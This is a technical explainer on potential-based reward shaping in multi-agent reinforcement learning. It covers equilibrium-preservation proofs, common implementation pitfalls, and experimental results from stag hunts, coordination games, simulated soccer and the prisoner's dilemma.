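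As with one agent, the ideal potential is the value function, which here means agent i's value at equilibrium. But the stag hunt has three equilibria with different values, so a designer who estimates the value function has to choose which equilibrium to use. That choice can affect which equilibrium the learners find, but it can't create or remove one.

Devlin and Kudenko proved only that potential-based rewards are safe. Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, adapting the one that Ng and colleagues had for a single agent. Their example has three states. From s₁, one agent chooses between a direct step to s₃, where the game ends, and a detour through s₂. The other agents' actions make no difference. Take any added reward F and compare what it pays on the two routes:

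Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃).

If F is potential-based, both routes collect the same shaping reward and Δ is zero. If Δ is positive, F gives the detour more than the direct step. Lu and colleagues then set the original reward for the direct step to Δ/2 and all other original rewards to 0. Without F, the direct step is better by Δ/2, but adding F makes the detour better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the detour is better without F and the direct step is better with it. For example, suppose F gives 1 only for entering s₂. Then Δ is 1 and the direct step gives 0.5, while adding F raises the detour's total from 0 to 1.

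The reward of Δ/2 was chosen so that shaping would change the equilibrium in this example. If the direct step had a reward of 2, the bonus of 1 would have changed nothing. So "necessary" means that for every F that isn't potential-based, there is some game, with transitions and rewards chosen for the purpose, whose equilibria F doesn't preserve. F may still preserve the equilibria of the game a designer actually has. The theorem on positive affine transformations has the same limit.

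For a single agent, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Potential-based shaping is only part of that set. Using the other changes safely requires knowing a lot about the task, and a designer who knew that much might not need shaping.

### Shaping as a starting table

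Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over its next actions a′. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the table's initial values.

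Compare two learners. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose that both have had the same experiences and that every entry has changed by the same amount in both tables so far. On the next experience, the shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The other learner has no shaping terms, but its entries for s′ are all higher by Φ(s′) and its entry for s is higher by Φ(s). Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, it comes out of the maximum, and both learners have the same error. Their tables therefore change by the same amount, and by induction they always differ by exactly Φ.

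The delayed stag hunt shows this in two updates. Let α be 0.5 and Q₀ be zero everywhere. Both hunters go for the stag, and the shaped learner receives its bonus of 9, so its estimate for stag rises from 0 to 4.5. The other learner receives no bonus, but its estimate for the next state is 10, which is discounted to 9, so its estimate for stag also rises from 0 to 4.5. When the payoff of 4 arrives, the shaped learner also receives a shaping reward of −10, and its estimate for that state goes from 0 to −3. The other learner's estimate goes from 10 to 7.

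Most learners choose actions based on the differences between Q-values in a state. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection all work this way. Adding the same constant to every action's Q-value in a state doesn't change these differences, so both learners choose each next action with the same probabilities.

Devlin and Kudenko extended the single-agent equivalence between shaping and initialization to many learners by letting each experience include every agent's action and reward. The same induction shows that agent i behaves the same whether the designer shapes its reward or starts its Q-table at Φ. The other agents therefore learn the same things in both cases, so the whole group's training is the same. Devlin and Kudenko say that similar proofs cover several algorithms that learn values for joint actions, such as Nash-Q and minimax-Q.

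This explains why shaping can matter so much without changing any equilibrium. With one Q-learner, the effect of the initial Q-values eventually disappears. With several, each agent's initial values influence its early choices, which affect what the others learn, so the group may settle at a different equilibrium. A potential can therefore also do harm. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to learn a task with a distant goal, while with high estimates in a deterministic environment it needs only polynomial time. He concludes that an agent that stores its values in a table might as well start with the right initial values instead of using shaping. Initial values are harder to set in a neural network, so shaping is the easier way to supply the same knowledge there.

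Potential-based shaping is equivalent to initializing the Q-table differently only when the potential is fixed. A potential that changes during training can also preserve the equilibria, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but no single initial Q-table reproduces its effect.

Policy-gradient methods have no such table, but shaping has a similar effect when they use complete returns. The shaping rewards from step t onward always add up to −Φ(sₜ), which doesn't depend on the action taken at step t. Shaping therefore acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from the return that changes how noisy the gradient estimate is without changing its average.

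### When the shaped rewards stop summing to zero

If each player in a two-player zero-sum game has its own potential, the two shaped rewards for a move from s to s′ add up to

γ[Φ₁(s′) + Φ₂(s′)] − [Φ₁(s) + Φ₂(s)].

In a two-player zero-sum game with γ below 1, the players' shaping rewards sum to zero on every move only if Φ₂ = −Φ₁. Designers can easily break this condition, for example by rewarding both soccer players for getting closer to the ball. Shaping still preserves the equilibria. The two shaped returns from any state s add up to a constant, −Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s), so one player's gain is the other's loss. But some software relies on the rewards summing to zero on every move.

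Programs for chess-like games often store a single value function, always from the point of view of the player about to move, and flip its sign to get the opponent's. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, train agents for Connect Four and Hex with this kind of update, known as negamax:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) − γV(s′)],

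where s′ is the position after move a. Their agents don't use shaping. Suppose someone added it, with a separate potential for each player, and suppose V(s′) were already exactly right for the opponent. Then −V(s′) would contain +Φ₂(s′) where the first player's own value has −Φ₁(s′), and the estimate for move a would be too high by γ[Φ₁(s′) + Φ₂(s′)]. That error depends on the move. Let one move be worth 0.5 and another 0, and let both players have a potential of 1 after the second move and 0 after the first. With γ = 0.9, the second move gains 1.8 and looks better. If Φ₂ = −Φ₁, the error vanishes.

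Minimax-DQN, as described in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019), defines both players' values from the first player's reward. If the designer shapes that reward with Φ₁, the second player's reward is automatically shaped with −Φ₁, which is sound, but the method can't use a separate hint for the second player. Independent learners with separate tables don't have this limitation, and neither does Nash-Q, which keeps values for each player.

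A common shortcut for computing exploitability also fails with separate potentials. In a zero-sum game the players' current returns cancel, so the shortcut adds up what each player would earn from its best response. Separate potentials shift that sum by −Φ₁(s₀) − Φ₂(s₀), so an agent far from equilibrium can appear to have reached it.

Building the potential from a comparison between the players can keep a two-player game zero-sum. Straka and Schmid (2025) did this for the strategy game Generals.io in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*. Their potential is a weighted sum of the log ratios of an agent's land, army and castles to its enemy's. Swapping the players flips the sign of each logarithm, so the shaped rewards still sum to zero. (A later agent, described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reached superhuman play without shaping.) A designer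 can also make any two potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ zero-sum by using (Φ₁ − Φ₂)/2 for the first player and its negative for the second.

Shaped rewards can sum to zero and still change a game's equilibria. OpenAI's Dota 2 system subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, which kept the game zero-sum. But *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) acknowledges that its shaped rewards only loosely follow the potential-based form and that the guarantees don't apply.

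### Shaping as a step in a proof

Since shaping changes no one's incentives, theorists can also use it to rewrite a game in a more convenient form. Ablin and Cohen (2025) do this in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, where they call it expected payoff redistribution. They study two-player zero-sum games that are symmetric, meaning that if the players swap policies, the first player's expected total payoff changes sign. The learner sees its opponent's actions but never the payoffs, and it aims to draw on average.

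That would be easier if every state were symmetric on its own, so that swapping the two players' actions in any state flipped the sign of that state's payoff. But a game can be symmetric overall without this. Suppose two players play two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the first player also loses 1 point in the first round and gains 1 point in the second. The total payoffs are symmetric, but neither round is, because a tie gives the first player −1 in the first round and +1 in the second.

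Ablin and Cohen's games last a fixed number of steps, with a separate set of states for each step and no discounting. They pick a reference action, called action 1. Their transformation subtracts u(s′, 1, 1), the first player's payoff if both play action 1, from all of the first player's payoffs in each state s′ of the next step. It then adds the expected value of that amount over s′ to the first player's payoffs at the current step. This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1, where Φ(s′) = u(s′, 1, 1) for states at the next step and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The only difference from the usual formula is that players receive the average over next states instead of the amount for the state they actually reach, which doesn't change expected returns. The second player's potential is −Φ, so the game remains zero-sum.

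In the rock-paper-scissors example, with rock as the reference, a tie in the second round pays 1. The transformation subtracts 1 from the second-round payoff and adds it to the first-round payoff, which removes the fee.

The full proof repeats the step from the last round back to the first, adding to the potentials each time. In the end, Φ(s) is the first player's expected total from s if both players choose action 1 from there on. The rewritten payoff of a pair of actions is how much this total changes if the players play that pair once, instead of both choosing action 1, and then return to action 1. Φ is zero at the start of the game because both players follow the same policy there, so swapping their policies leaves the total unchanged, but by symmetry it must also reverse the total's sign. Every pair of policies therefore keeps its expected total, and Ablin and Cohen show that every state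 of the rewritten game is symmetric.

The learner can't rewrite the payoffs itself because it can't see them, but it doesn't need to. It runs an algorithm designed for games with symmetric states, using only the actions it observes. Over T episodes, its expected total payoff stays within order n√(T|S|H) of zero, where n is the number of actions, |S| the number of states and H the number of steps. The rewritten payoffs can be up to H times larger than the originals, because rewards from later steps accumulate in earlier ones.

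## When does the shaping guarantee fail?

Potential-based shaping leaves equilibria unchanged because later shaping terms fully cancel every bonus an agent receives. Training code can easily omit the cancelling terms or change their size. The agent's total shaping reward then depends on its actions, which can change the equilibria.

### The end of the episode

When an episode ends after N steps, the sum of the shaping rewards contains the term γᴺΦ(s_N). The agents' actions affect the final state s_N, so this term can change their incentives.

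Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9 and receive their payoffs as soon as they choose. Both have a potential of 10 in the state after mutual cooperation and 0 everywhere else. If both cooperate, each gets 3 plus a shaping bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The next step would cancel this bonus by subtracting the potential of 10, which is worth 9 after discounting. If the episode ends before that step, cooperating with a cooperator gives 12 and defecting gives 5, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. It is not an equilibrium under the original payoffs, because each agent could gain 2 by defecting. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the shaped game is a stag hunt.

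*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with one agent and two final states. The first state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent gets 100 + 10γ from the first and 1,000γ from the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ's two-agent example uses a coordination game due to Boutilier. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which pays 9, and a risky one, which pays 10 if both agents then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Failing to match is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could take the safe route instead. Grześ stops the game after two moves and gives the failure state a large potential, which makes failing to match an equilibrium. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 25 is enough, since 0.81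 × 25 = 20.25 exceeds the gap of 20 between matching and failing.

The fix is to set the potential to zero in the state where a trajectory ends. The same state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem back one step, leaving γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁) uncancelled. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that when the potential is learned, the designer has to explicitly set it to zero there, because training won't necessarily do so.

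The rule of setting the final potential to zero also applies to episodes that the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. It does not apply if the learner treats the cut-off as a pause and adds its own estimate of the value of continuing. Once learned, that estimate already contains −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term, so also setting the potential to zero would introduce an error.

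Giving every final state the same nonzero potential is safe if γ = 1 and every episode reaches a final state. With γ below 1, the leftover term depends on how soon the episode ends. For the same reason, adding a constant c to every reward can change the equilibria of a game whose length the agents influence. Adding c is equivalent to using a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, including final states. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 per step adds 10 to the discounted return of an agent that never finishes, but only 1 to that of an agent that finishes in one step.

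### The wrong discount factor

The γ in the shaping formula has to be the one the agents use to discount their rewards. Some implementations leave it out and pay Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which can be rewritten as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

Shaping that omits the discount factor adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals the correct shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) plus an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′). The correct term cancels over time, but the extra reward remains on every step, so agents receive more the longer they stay in high-potential states. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 after mutual cooperation, each cooperative round adds an extra reward of 1, which is less than the 2 that an agent gains by defecting. With a potential above 20, the extra reward would exceed that gain, and cooperating in every round would be an equilibrium without any threat of punishment.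 If the shaping formula uses some other discount δ, the extra reward is (δ − γ)Φ(s′), which penalizes high-potential states when δ < γ.

In most of the experiments in *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) used a shaping discount of 1 and an agent discount of 0.95. The agents carried items between machines in a simulated factory, and the potential counted finished tasks (+1 each), steps (−0.1 each), collisions (−0.4 each) and other rule violations. Ritz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires equal discounts, but they call the practical impact negligible, citing their fourth experiment. That experiment can't support the claim, because the agents' discount was also 1, each episode ended in a state with zero potential, and they ran no mismatched version for comparison.

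A more basic problem with using this work as evidence about shaping is that the changes in potential were the agents' only reward, so there was no separate task whose equilibria the shaping could have preserved or changed. With equal discounts and a zero final potential, these changes add up to the same total for every joint policy, so in the fourth experiment as described, no behaviour is better than any other. One group of agents nevertheless learned to finish its tasks and to freeze during emergency signals. Perhaps their networks had not learned to anticipate the final change in potential, which cancels earlier gains, or the code differed from the description. In the other experiments, the agents' entire incentive came from terms that correct shaping would have cancelled. Those terms worked well as ordinary rewards. With four agents, penalties for rule violations made violations notably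 rarer without slowing the work.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by basing it on the agent's latest value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrived in s′. The agent repays the potential that s had on arrival, even if the designer has changed it since. Each bonus and its repayment then use the same number, everything cancels as before, and the total is −Φ(s₀, t₀).

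If the code instead looks up the current potential each time, the cancellation fails. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose two cooperators receive their bonus of 9 and the potential then falls from 10 to 4 before they leave the state. Each repays 4, which is worth 3.6 after discounting, so cooperating is worth 3 + 9 − 3.6 = 8.4, more than the 5 from defecting.

Devlin and Kudenko found that an agent can converge even if its potential never does, which earlier researchers had thought impossible. They tested a single agent in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, the agent received a new random potential between 0 and 50 for every state it entered. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the current distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. In 100 runs of each version, the agents learned the 41-step route, though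 more slowly than without shaping.

They also used Boutilier's coordination game, with the safe route worth 5. The two agents had separate random potentials, and in one version the failure state had a potential between 35 and 50 while all other states had at most 15. Without shaping, the agents learned to match on the risky route less than 10% of the time. Both kinds of random shaping raised that share, and no pair settled on failing to match. Each episode was long enough to pass through the game several times, so the large bonus for entering the failure state was subtracted again when the agents left it. In Grześ's version, the game ends before that subtraction, and a potential of the same size creates a new equilibrium.

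An initial Q-table can't replace a changing potential, because it can include Φ(s, t₀) but not later changes. When a shaped learner first enters a state whose potential has changed, its update differs from the initialized learner's by αγ[Φ(s′, t′) − Φ(s′, t₀)]. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a rise in potential from 0 to 10, the difference is 4.5. It affects only the value of the action the agent just took, so it can change which action looks best. Under the usual conditions, a single agent will eventually correct this difference, but several agents may settle at a different equilibrium. Resetting the table after every change would not make the two learners equivalent, because it would erase what the agent has learned.

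The theorem applies to the game's equilibria, but a learning algorithm can still misjudge actions if the potential changes during learning. Suppose a state's potential rises from 0 to 10, and a hunter last tried stag there before the rise and hare after it. The rise then lowers the hunter's estimate of hare's value by up to 10 relative to stag's, until the hunter has tried both again often enough.

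Many deep learning systems also store past experiences and train on them repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping* distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the system keeps the old potential for the state the agent left but uses a new one for the state it entered, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential is valid shaping at that moment, but the learner faces a slightly different problem after each update.

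### Potentials that depend on actions

Advice is often about actions, such as "hunt stag here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended potentials to cover it by paying γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The credit for an action now arrives with the previous step's reward, so when the agent comes to choose that action, only the cost remains. Its shaped values are

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a),

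and the shift is no longer the same for every action. An agent that picks the highest Q′ can therefore choose wrongly. Against a partner who hunts stag, stag is worth 4 and hare 3. If the designer recommends stag with a potential of 2, the shaped values are 2 and 3, and the hunter goes for the hare. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses. This is possible for a learner with a Q-table, but a policy-gradient learner that simply maximises its shaped return has no such step.

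In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tried to let designers use any reward for good behaviour, R†, as potential-based shaping. In their method, a second value function learns the potential Φ from −R† while the agent trains. Once Φ has converged, the shaping reward equals R† on average. They argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent has no initial potential to add back when choosing actions, so its optimal policy is unchanged. They tested the method in a 20 × 20 grid, with advice that rewarded moving right or down, towards the goal. When the advice was given as a plain reward, agents got worse over time because they found loops that kept collecting it. Agents given the advice through the learned potential reached the goal sooner than agents without advice.

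The two claims are hard to reconcile because an agent that receives R† on average at every step has the same incentives as if the designer had added R† directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, an R† of 3 for cooperating would make cooperation dominant. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, located the error in the proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The agent's values shift by the current potential Φₜ, so correcting by the starting potential Φ₀ is right only for the first action. In a 2 × 2 grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal, agents using the original method never learned the shortest route, even with more exploration.

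Adding back Φₜ fixed this but slowed learning even when the advice was good. Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged. Their agent learns Q from the original reward and chooses actions by Q − ξΦ, where the weight ξ falls to zero during training. It found the best route despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice.

### Curiosity bonuses and hidden states

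Curiosity bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. They depend on the agent's history and usually aren't potential-based, so they can change which policy is optimal. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts them to a potential-based form by subtracting, at the end of the episode, the total bonus the agent was expected to collect. In two small grid environments, this kept agents from settling on suboptimal policies and could also speed up training.

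Generalized Reward Matching, a later method from the same group, can cancel each bonus gradually, as long as it finishes by the end of the episode. Later subtractions must be larger to offset discounting. With γ = 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 1 three steps later requires subtracting 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. The proof is for one agent, but the bonuses and subtractions cancel in every episode whatever the other agents do, so the argument also applies to Nash equilibria.

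Both methods need episodes that end. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping*, they also failed to beat unshaped exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. A third method from the group kept the benefit of curiosity there. It uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus so that worse actions never look better. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, which is much harder to justify with several learners because each one's best action depends on the others' current policies.

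The guarantee still holds when agents can't see the full state. The shaping rewards cancel along every sequence of states, whatever the agents can see, so a training program may compute potentials from information that the agents lack. In a card game, the potential could depend on both players' hands. Given everything a player has seen so far, the expected potential of the current state is the same whichever card it plays next, so shaping changes the expected return of every option by the same amount. The guarantee no longer applies if the player can use its rewards as information during play. For example, if its network takes the last reward as an input, a shaping reward based on the opponent's hand reveals something about that hand, which changes the game.

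### Rewards that only preserve order

In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) replace the reward entirely. A neural network learns a dense reward for each agent by predicting which of two stretches of play earned more of the original, sparse reward. The method rests on a theorem that, with the other agents' policies fixed, agent i has the same best responses under the old and new rewards if both rank every pair of trajectories the same way. Abboud and Gal conclude that if this is true for every agent, the Nash equilibria are the same too.

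The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic, and the proof treats the other agents' actions as deterministic too, so agent i only has to choose the trajectory it ranks highest. If the others randomise, each of its policies produces a probability distribution over trajectories, and the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. For example, raising the stag hunt's 4 to 100 keeps every hunter's ranking of the outcomes but moves the mixed equilibrium from p = 2/3 to p = 2/99, because a hunter is now indifferent when 100p = 3p + 2(1 − p). The result therefore holds only for equilibria in which nobody randomises. This is consistent with Tewolde's theorem that only positive affine transformations preserve the equilibria of every game.

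The learned reward also matches the order only approximately. Abboud and Gal tested it on 8, 16 and 32 agents that had to keep reaching new goals on a crowded grid without blocking each other. The original reward gave 0.01 for each waypoint an agent entered, delivered in a lump every 20 steps to make it sparse. With 16 independent learners, the total waypoint reward was about 1,213 without shaping, 1,307 with a potential based on distance to the goal, and 2,156 with ARMS. When the original reward arrived at every step, ARMS gave no advantage.

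A higher reward did not mean that the agents did the task. With the exploration setting used in those runs, the 16 agents together reached about one goal every two 256-step episodes. Many had learned to step back and forth over a waypoint, collecting its reward every other step. Much more exploration raised the count to about eight goals per episode, or half a goal per agent. Abboud and Gal attribute the problem to a feedback loop in which the reward network receives data only from the agents' narrow behaviour and then reinforces it. But agents also earn the original reward by stepping back and forth, so a reward that preserved its order exactly would have the same loophole.

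## Why can shaped agents end at a different equilibrium?

Equilibrium-preserving shaping can still change which equilibrium agents reach, because it can change which actions they try while learning. In the stag hunt, for example, such shaping preserves all three equilibria, but which one a pair of learners reaches depends on where they start, how they update and what they try along the way.

### Basins of attraction

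Let x and y be the two hunters' probabilities of choosing stag. The first hunter gets 4y on average from stag and 2 + y from hare, so its payoff changes with x at a rate of 3y − 2. The second hunter's payoff changes with y at a rate of 3x − 2. A hunter that improves its policy in small steps therefore moves towards stag only while its partner's probability is above 2/3. If both start above 2/3, they end at stag, and if both start below it, they end at hare.

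If one hunter starts above 2/3 and the other below, the first moves towards hare and the second towards stag. The sum x + y changes at a rate of 3(x + y) − 4, so it grows if it starts above 4/3 and shrinks if it starts below. So hunters who start at 0.9 and 0.5 end at stag, and hunters who start at 0.9 and 0.4 end at hare.

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. If both initial probabilities are uniformly random, stag's basin covers 2/9 of cases and hare's covers 7/9. The learners reach the mixed equilibrium only if x + y is exactly 4/3, and even then a tiny error moves them away from it.

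Tang, Yu and colleagues proved a bound for stag hunts in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. Let ε be what a hunter loses by switching alone from mutual stag, divided by what it loses by switching alone from mutual hare. If ε is below 1, policy gradient from a uniformly random start finds mutual stag with probability at most (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²). With ε = 1/2, as here, the bound is 5/9. For small, exact gradient steps, the actual probability is 2ε²/(1 + ε)², which gives 2/9 and falls much faster than the bound as stag gets riskier. If mutual stag pays 4, lone hare 3, mutual hare 1 and lone stag −100, the bound is about 2% and the actual probability about 0.02%, so restarting training from new random policies is a poor remedy.

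Mutual stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that every player earns more there than at any other equilibrium. Mutual hare is risk-dominant, because a hunter who deviates from it alone loses 2, while one who deviates from mutual stag alone loses only 1. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is also the best response to a partner who chooses each action with equal probability, and its equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018), in *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, point out that when the payoff for hunting stag alone is low enough, even slight doubt about the partner makes an agent play safe.

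The two criteria can select the same equilibrium. If a lone hare hunter earned 1 instead of 3, an agent would lose 3 by leaving mutual stag, the threshold would drop from 2/3 to 2/5, and stag's basin of attraction would grow from 22% to 68% of starting points.

### What a potential can change

A state potential cannot make that kind of change. In the one-shot stag hunt, it does not change the payoff differences, so the basins of attraction also stay the same. It can have an effect only through states between the choice and the end of the game.

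The delayed stag hunt, where the payoffs arrive one step after the choice, has such states. Suppose again that γ is 0.9 and that the state after mutual stag has a potential of 10. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability p, the true value of stag is 3.6p and that of hare is 1.8 + 0.9p, with or without shaping. But a Q-learner whose table starts at zero collects the bonus of 9 for mutual stag before it has learned anything about the next step, so at first it values stag at about 9p. Even if the learner knows the true value of hare, it then prefers stag whenever p is above 2/9.

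This lasts only until the learner finds that the shaping bonus is later subtracted. Its estimate for the state after mutual stag falls from 0 towards 4 − 10 = −6, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it gets halfway there in about seven visits. If both hunters' probabilities of choosing stag have passed 2/3 by then, they keep choosing stag, and otherwise they drift back to hare.

Learners that wait for complete returns don't have this window. Shaping leaves their average gradient unchanged, so in the delayed stag hunt x + y must still exceed 4/3, apart from the effects of noise. Potentials should therefore matter most for methods like Q-learning that learn from their own unfinished estimates of later states.

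### Good and misleading potentials

Devlin and Kudenko tested the effect in 2011 on Boutilier's coordination game, which has a safe route worth 9 and a risky one worth 10 if the agents then choose matching actions and −10 if they don't. They trained pairs of independent Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated each condition 100 times. One condition had no shaping. Another had potentials of 5 at the start, 10 in the state where the agents must match, and 15 in the state after a match. A misleading condition gave the 15 to the state after a mismatch instead.

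Without shaping, the agents learned to match on the risky route 72% of the time. With the good potential they did so 100% of the time, and after 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to match than unshaped agents ever became. With the misleading potential they never did, and took the safe route instead. They didn't learn to mismatch because that isn't an equilibrium. They settled on the safe route after 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle, so the misleading potential led to a worse equilibrium faster. When Devlin and Kudenko instead gave rewards of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the same states and never took them back, the agents did learn to mismatch.

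Under the misleading potential, the agents received 5 for mismatching and lost 10 for matching. The first agent should choose the risky route over a guaranteed reward of 9 only if it expects a match more than 95% of the time, so a few early mismatches can be enough to make it abandon that route.

Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reran the game with a safe payoff of 5, which lowers the required confidence to 75%, and with only 500 episodes of training. Unshaped agents rarely find the best equilibrium in this version. The misleading potential helped, and on average it did even better than the good one. Devlin attributes this to the potential drawing agents onto the risky route, where they had more chances to discover that matching is rewarded. A potential that favoured the safe route made the agents take that route every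 time. The same misleading potential ruined training in one version of the game and improved it in another, so it is hard to judge a potential without trying it.

### Soccer

RoboCup KeepAway is a simulated soccer drill in which one team, the keepers, tries to hold the ball in a small area while a smaller team, the takers, tries to win it. Devlin trained one team at a time against hand-coded opponents, with agents learning independently and 30 repeats per setting. The potential increased with the distance between teammates, because a spread-out team is harder to mark and covers more passes. The table compares teams that had this potential with unshaped teams.

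| Learning team | Pitch | Speed | Final play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keepers against 2 takers | 20 m | Same or faster, depending on how the agents described the state | Better, though with one description only at p = 0.07 |
| 2 takers against 3 keepers | 20 m, 30 m | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2 takers against 3 keepers | 40 m | Better start | Worse |
| 2 takers against 3 keepers | 50 m | Ahead for about 8 hours of training | Same |
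| 3 takers against 4 keepers | 40 m, 50 m | Faster on the 50 m pitch | Better |
| 4 takers against 5 keepers | 40 m, 50 m | Faster | Better |

On the 40 m pitch, the unshaped pair of takers caught up with the shaped pair after two hours of training and was significantly better after eight. An earlier two-page report, *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* (Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko, 2011), included two results chosen to represent the benefits of shaping, but not the 40 m result.

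Devlin also tried advice about roles, which encouraged one taker to tackle and the others to mark opponents. This worked well for two takers. With more takers, several were encouraged to mark but not told whom, so they kept switching between opponents. Teams of four with this advice ended up performing as well as unshaped teams or slightly better. Shaping changed the final behaviour in the soccer experiments, but it is unclear whether the teams reached different equilibria, because Devlin measured how long each side kept the ball, not exploitability.

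More recently, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of potential in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained all eleven players of one team in a football simulator against a scripted opponent, with a reward only for goals. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, measures how well an image of each state fits a written instruction, such as one describing cooperative attacking. This similarity is the potential, which is set to zero at the end of the episode. Every 50 rounds of training, a larger model processes a video replay and picks the next instruction from a prepared list.

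Against an easy opponent, the method reached a higher final win rate than all four baselines, but three of them improved faster. Its advantage was larger against a hard opponent, where the same three baselines stopped improving after about 15 million of the 28 million training steps. In these baselines' policies, Ma and colleagues saw one player dribble towards goal while teammates ran to the edge of the pitch. One of these baselines also used potential-based shaping, with a potential that scored each position on the pitch by how much danger it had led to at the 2018 World Cup. So having a potential wasn't enough, and the method's advantage came from the content of its potential or from switching between instructions.

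Shaping also sometimes makes no significant difference. Two takers on the 20 m and 30 m pitches quickly learned to play well without it, and Devlin concludes that designing a potential is unnecessary in such easy cases.

### Potentials from equilibria and plans

A designer who knows which equilibrium to aim for can use that equilibrium's state values as the potential. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this for a repeated dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator pays 4 instead of the usual 5. Each agent remembers only the last round, which allows sixteen deterministic strategies. Pavlov, which cooperates if both players chose the same action last time and defects otherwise, is the best of those that are an equilibrium against themselves after every history. The potential of each state is therefore its value under Pavlov.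 With γ = 0.9, and ignoring random exploration, that value is 30 if the last two actions matched and 28 if they differed.

Giving an agent this potential is equivalent to starting its Q-table at these values. After a round of mutual cooperation, both actions start with a value of 30. Defecting against a cooperator yields 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, and mutual defection yields 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. Only mutual cooperation, at 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, matches the initial value, so the agent tends to return to cooperating. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5, defecting would yield 30.2, more than cooperating. Pavlov is not an equilibrium of that game, and Babes and colleagues note that a cooperative equilibrium of this kind would require remembering two rounds.

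Each pairing played 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds, and scores are average payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds. Two ordinary Q-learners scored 1.51 at the 25th percentile and 2.78 at the median. When one of them had the potential, it scored 2.25 and 2.79. Shaping thus improved the lower-scoring runs but barely changed the median. The shaped agent could still exploit an opponent that always cooperated, earning nearly 4 per round. The method was sensitive to learning rates, and if the opponent learned too slowly, the shaped agent adapted first and lost its influence.

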